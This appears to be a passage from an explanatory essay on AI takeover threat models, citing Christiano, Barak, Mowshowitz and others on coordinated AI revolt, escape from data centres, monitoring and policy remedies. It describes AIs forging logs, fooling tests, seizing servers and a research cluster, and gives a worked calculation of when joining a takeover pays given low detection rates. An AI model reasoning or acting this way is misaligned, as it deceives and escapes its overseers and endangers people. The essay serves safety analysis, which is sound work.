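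However, an AI that waits to take over may be replaced by a newer model before it gets the chance. This gives it a reason to act early unless it expects its successors to share its aims. The researcher who responded to *AI 2027* thinks a capable model would foresee being replaced and escape from its data centre as a precaution. But that attempt could fail and give people the kind of warning that waiting is meant to avoid.

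Some AI systems might not wait until they could take over the world before pursuing their aims. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post by Katja Grace on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that there are many ways to spread values a little without ruling the world. People's tastes change constantly, from opera to rock'n'roll, and an AI system could try to influence them openly. If most misaligned systems did this, people would see their unusual aims early. But developers would probably train against any influence they noticed, which could again favour systems that influenced people more subtly.

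Other critics of the takeover argument expect very capable AI to grow rich by selling its work. It would then benefit from stable property rights, and robbing people who owned very little might not be worth a fight. Defenders reply that AI might want the land and materials that people live on, and that people who still had any power could use it against the AI. AI that earns its wealth lawfully therefore seems safest for people while it gains more from trading with them than from replacing them.

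### The case for takeover first

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains why many AI systems might turn against people at the same time. He imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, make most trades, would fight any wars, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single misbehaving system is usually a small problem, because the others would stop it or report it. But they may all behave well only because a takeover would fail. Once a joint takeover could succeed, joining it could become a good strategy for all of them at once.

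He compares this to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable states. In one, each system obeys because it expects the others to obey and to crush it if it rebels alone. In the other, each expects the others to rebel, so none has that reason to obey. The systems could share the flaw because developers trained them in similar ways.

The talk also describes a scale of cheating. A system might flatter its users, write code that fools their tests, forge logs, or take over a server to hide its errors. At the far end, AI systems disempower humanity so that nobody can ever correct their scores. Christiano thought people would probably not see AI move gradually along this scale, because a half-measure that people detect is a mistake from the system's point of view. Training against half-measures might teach a system that if it misbehaves at all, it should do so on a large scale.

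In 2026, agents forged logs and took over a research cluster, so several of the intermediate steps came early and in public. This suggests that those agents were not patient schemers. It is weaker evidence about their successors, because developers will have trained them with those incidents in mind.

Christiano's estimates of the danger, which are personal judgments, have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he warned of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He thinks the chance of takeover would be around 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

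He raised them mainly because of evidence that AI was progressing faster. AI had made enormous advances in mathematics in October, and data from Anthropic suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6–12 months. According to Infobae, three METR researchers reviewed the company's private data and reached a similar conclusion, but they could not publish the results, so outsiders can't check them. Evidence about the pace of progress can help people estimate when AI might be able to take over, but not whether it would try.

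Wiblin's summary of the lectures draws heavily on the Hugging Face attack to address that question. He writes that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large exceptions, since that ambition separates a takeover from an ordinary break-in.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people disagree with Christiano mostly about whether a similar incident with a far more capable model could grow beyond recovery. Mowshowitz finds that outcome plausible, because a system that had seized control of its own grading might need to seize more to protect that control. But he adds that the AI might stop because it had its reward or judged going further too risky, and that people might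 notice before the damage became irreversible.

The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman argues that AI can cause harm short of extinction, which people would notice and which would give them an opportunity to stop it. He makes this case in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate from October 2026. Shapira objects that he can't see anyone at the AI companies with an emergency shutdown button. Korman answers that another company could alert OpenAI and, if OpenAI could no longer stop its systems, the president could order a drone strike. This plan could work against a failure confined to one data centre, but it would be much less useful against agents that had already spread to computers around the world, or against an AI that waited and gave nobody a reason to raise the alarm.

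Both sides expect people to depend on AI monitors. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano predicts large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will need AI to review other AI. He and Barak disagree about how much people could trust the reviewers. Researchers could partly settle this by giving a model and its monitor a shared reason to hide something, then measuring how often the monitor reports it.

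### How disorder could help a takeover

Christiano points out that a war or another outside shock could lead previously obedient AI systems to revolt. People would find it harder to detect and respond to problems, and strange behaviour would stand out less. If a few systems then misbehaved, others might conclude that people were losing control and join in. His 2019 story of cascading automation failures also starts with a crisis, but in that story the first systems malfunction by accident.

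Widespread crime could overstretch investigators, which would make it less risky for an AI system to join a takeover attempt, just as it makes fraud less risky. Suppose a system would gain 10 from joining a successful takeover and lose 90 if punished after a failed one. If punishment is certain after a failure, the system should join only if it thinks the takeover has at least a 90% chance of success. If investigators would identify only one in ten participants, a chance of about 47% is enough.

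Disorder could also make a takeover harder to recognise. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Years of fraud would make this worse, because people used to scam messages might ignore a genuine instruction to disconnect their computers.

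*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from industrial safety to this kind of gradual weakening. Controls can become inadequate long before an event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators then often mistakenly fix only what caused that event. After a failed takeover attempt, for example, a developer might retrain the model involved but do nothing about its exhausted monitoring team. Regular audits can reveal such weaknesses beforehand, and a lack of audits is a warning sign.

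But disorder could also hinder a takeover. It could interrupt the supply of the chips, electricity and data centres that AI needs. Angry voters might also demand restrictions on AI, as they do in Barak's story. A patient AI system might therefore prefer an orderly society. It might even help the police catch fraudsters and rogue agents, because those agents use up computing power and make people suspicious of AI. In that case, a fall in crime would not show that the risk of takeover had fallen. A sudden crisis would probably suit such a system better than a decade of fraud, because people would have less time to remove AI from important jobs.

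### Where the remedies conflict

Restricting access to the most capable models would keep some tools away from criminals, but it would also give more power to whoever controlled access. Barak worries that a small group of unelected people could end up controlling AI. He points out that legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch. If a restriction let ministries and security agencies keep the best models but took them away from judges, journalists and auditors, it would weaken the institutions meant to check the government.

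Restrictions could even increase crime. In the worked example of the enforcement model, a crime wave became possible once there were at least eight opportunities for fraud per investigation. Suppose that when everyone has access to a strong model, there are 2,000 opportunities and 300 investigations a month, a ratio of 6.7. A ban halves the opportunities to 1,000, but banks and police lose their tools too, and investigations fall to 100. The ratio rises to 10, which makes a crime wave possible. If the government exempted banks and police from the ban, the ratio would fall to 3.3. An exemption is better for fighting fraud, but officials would have to choose whom to trust.

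Barak thinks AI models' refusals to share knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon mainly delay misuse, because freely available models keep improving. More generally, he favours wide access with close monitoring. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well ask an American model for help, but one who fears detection might not. Monitoring could also deter some fraudsters without excluding honest users. It reduces privacy, however, since the developer has to examine what people ask. Barak suggests leaving this to AI monitors with strict rules about what they can report and how long they keep data, although a future government could loosen those rules.

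Wide access also has mixed effects on the risk of takeover. Millions of users may discover faults that would have stayed hidden inside a company or a security agency. But every new use adds to society's dependence on AI, and in Christiano's 2023 scenario that dependence makes a joint takeover possible.

Retraining creates a different conflict, because penalising an AI system for every theft the company detects may reduce customers' losses now but teach the system to hide its thefts. When an offence is very serious, Christiano hopes that developers won't simply add it to the training data as an example of what not to do. They could keep it as evidence of what the system is like, and withdraw the system or limit its powers while they look for the cause. A bank with forty thousand unanswered calls would find it hard to accept either restriction.

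Slowing AI development would probably do more to prevent a takeover than to reduce crime. Gibbs reports that Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down safely later. A pause would give researchers time to work on alignment and security, but criminals would keep the models they already had. Barak doubts that a pause would automatically help society adapt, because governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change. So far, they seem to have reacted slowly to fraud too. Barak also warns that if companies could still sell existing models during a pause, they might compete even harder for customers.

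Some precautions work against both dangers. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model and for the model to escape. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving each AI system only the permissions and resources its task requires, and keeping AI out of some jobs, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The bank in the invented case could let its phone system freeze accounts but require a visit to a branch to reopen them. Thieves would then gain much less by fooling the system, and a misaligned AI would gain much less by controlling it, but honest customers with frozen accounts would have to queue at a branch.
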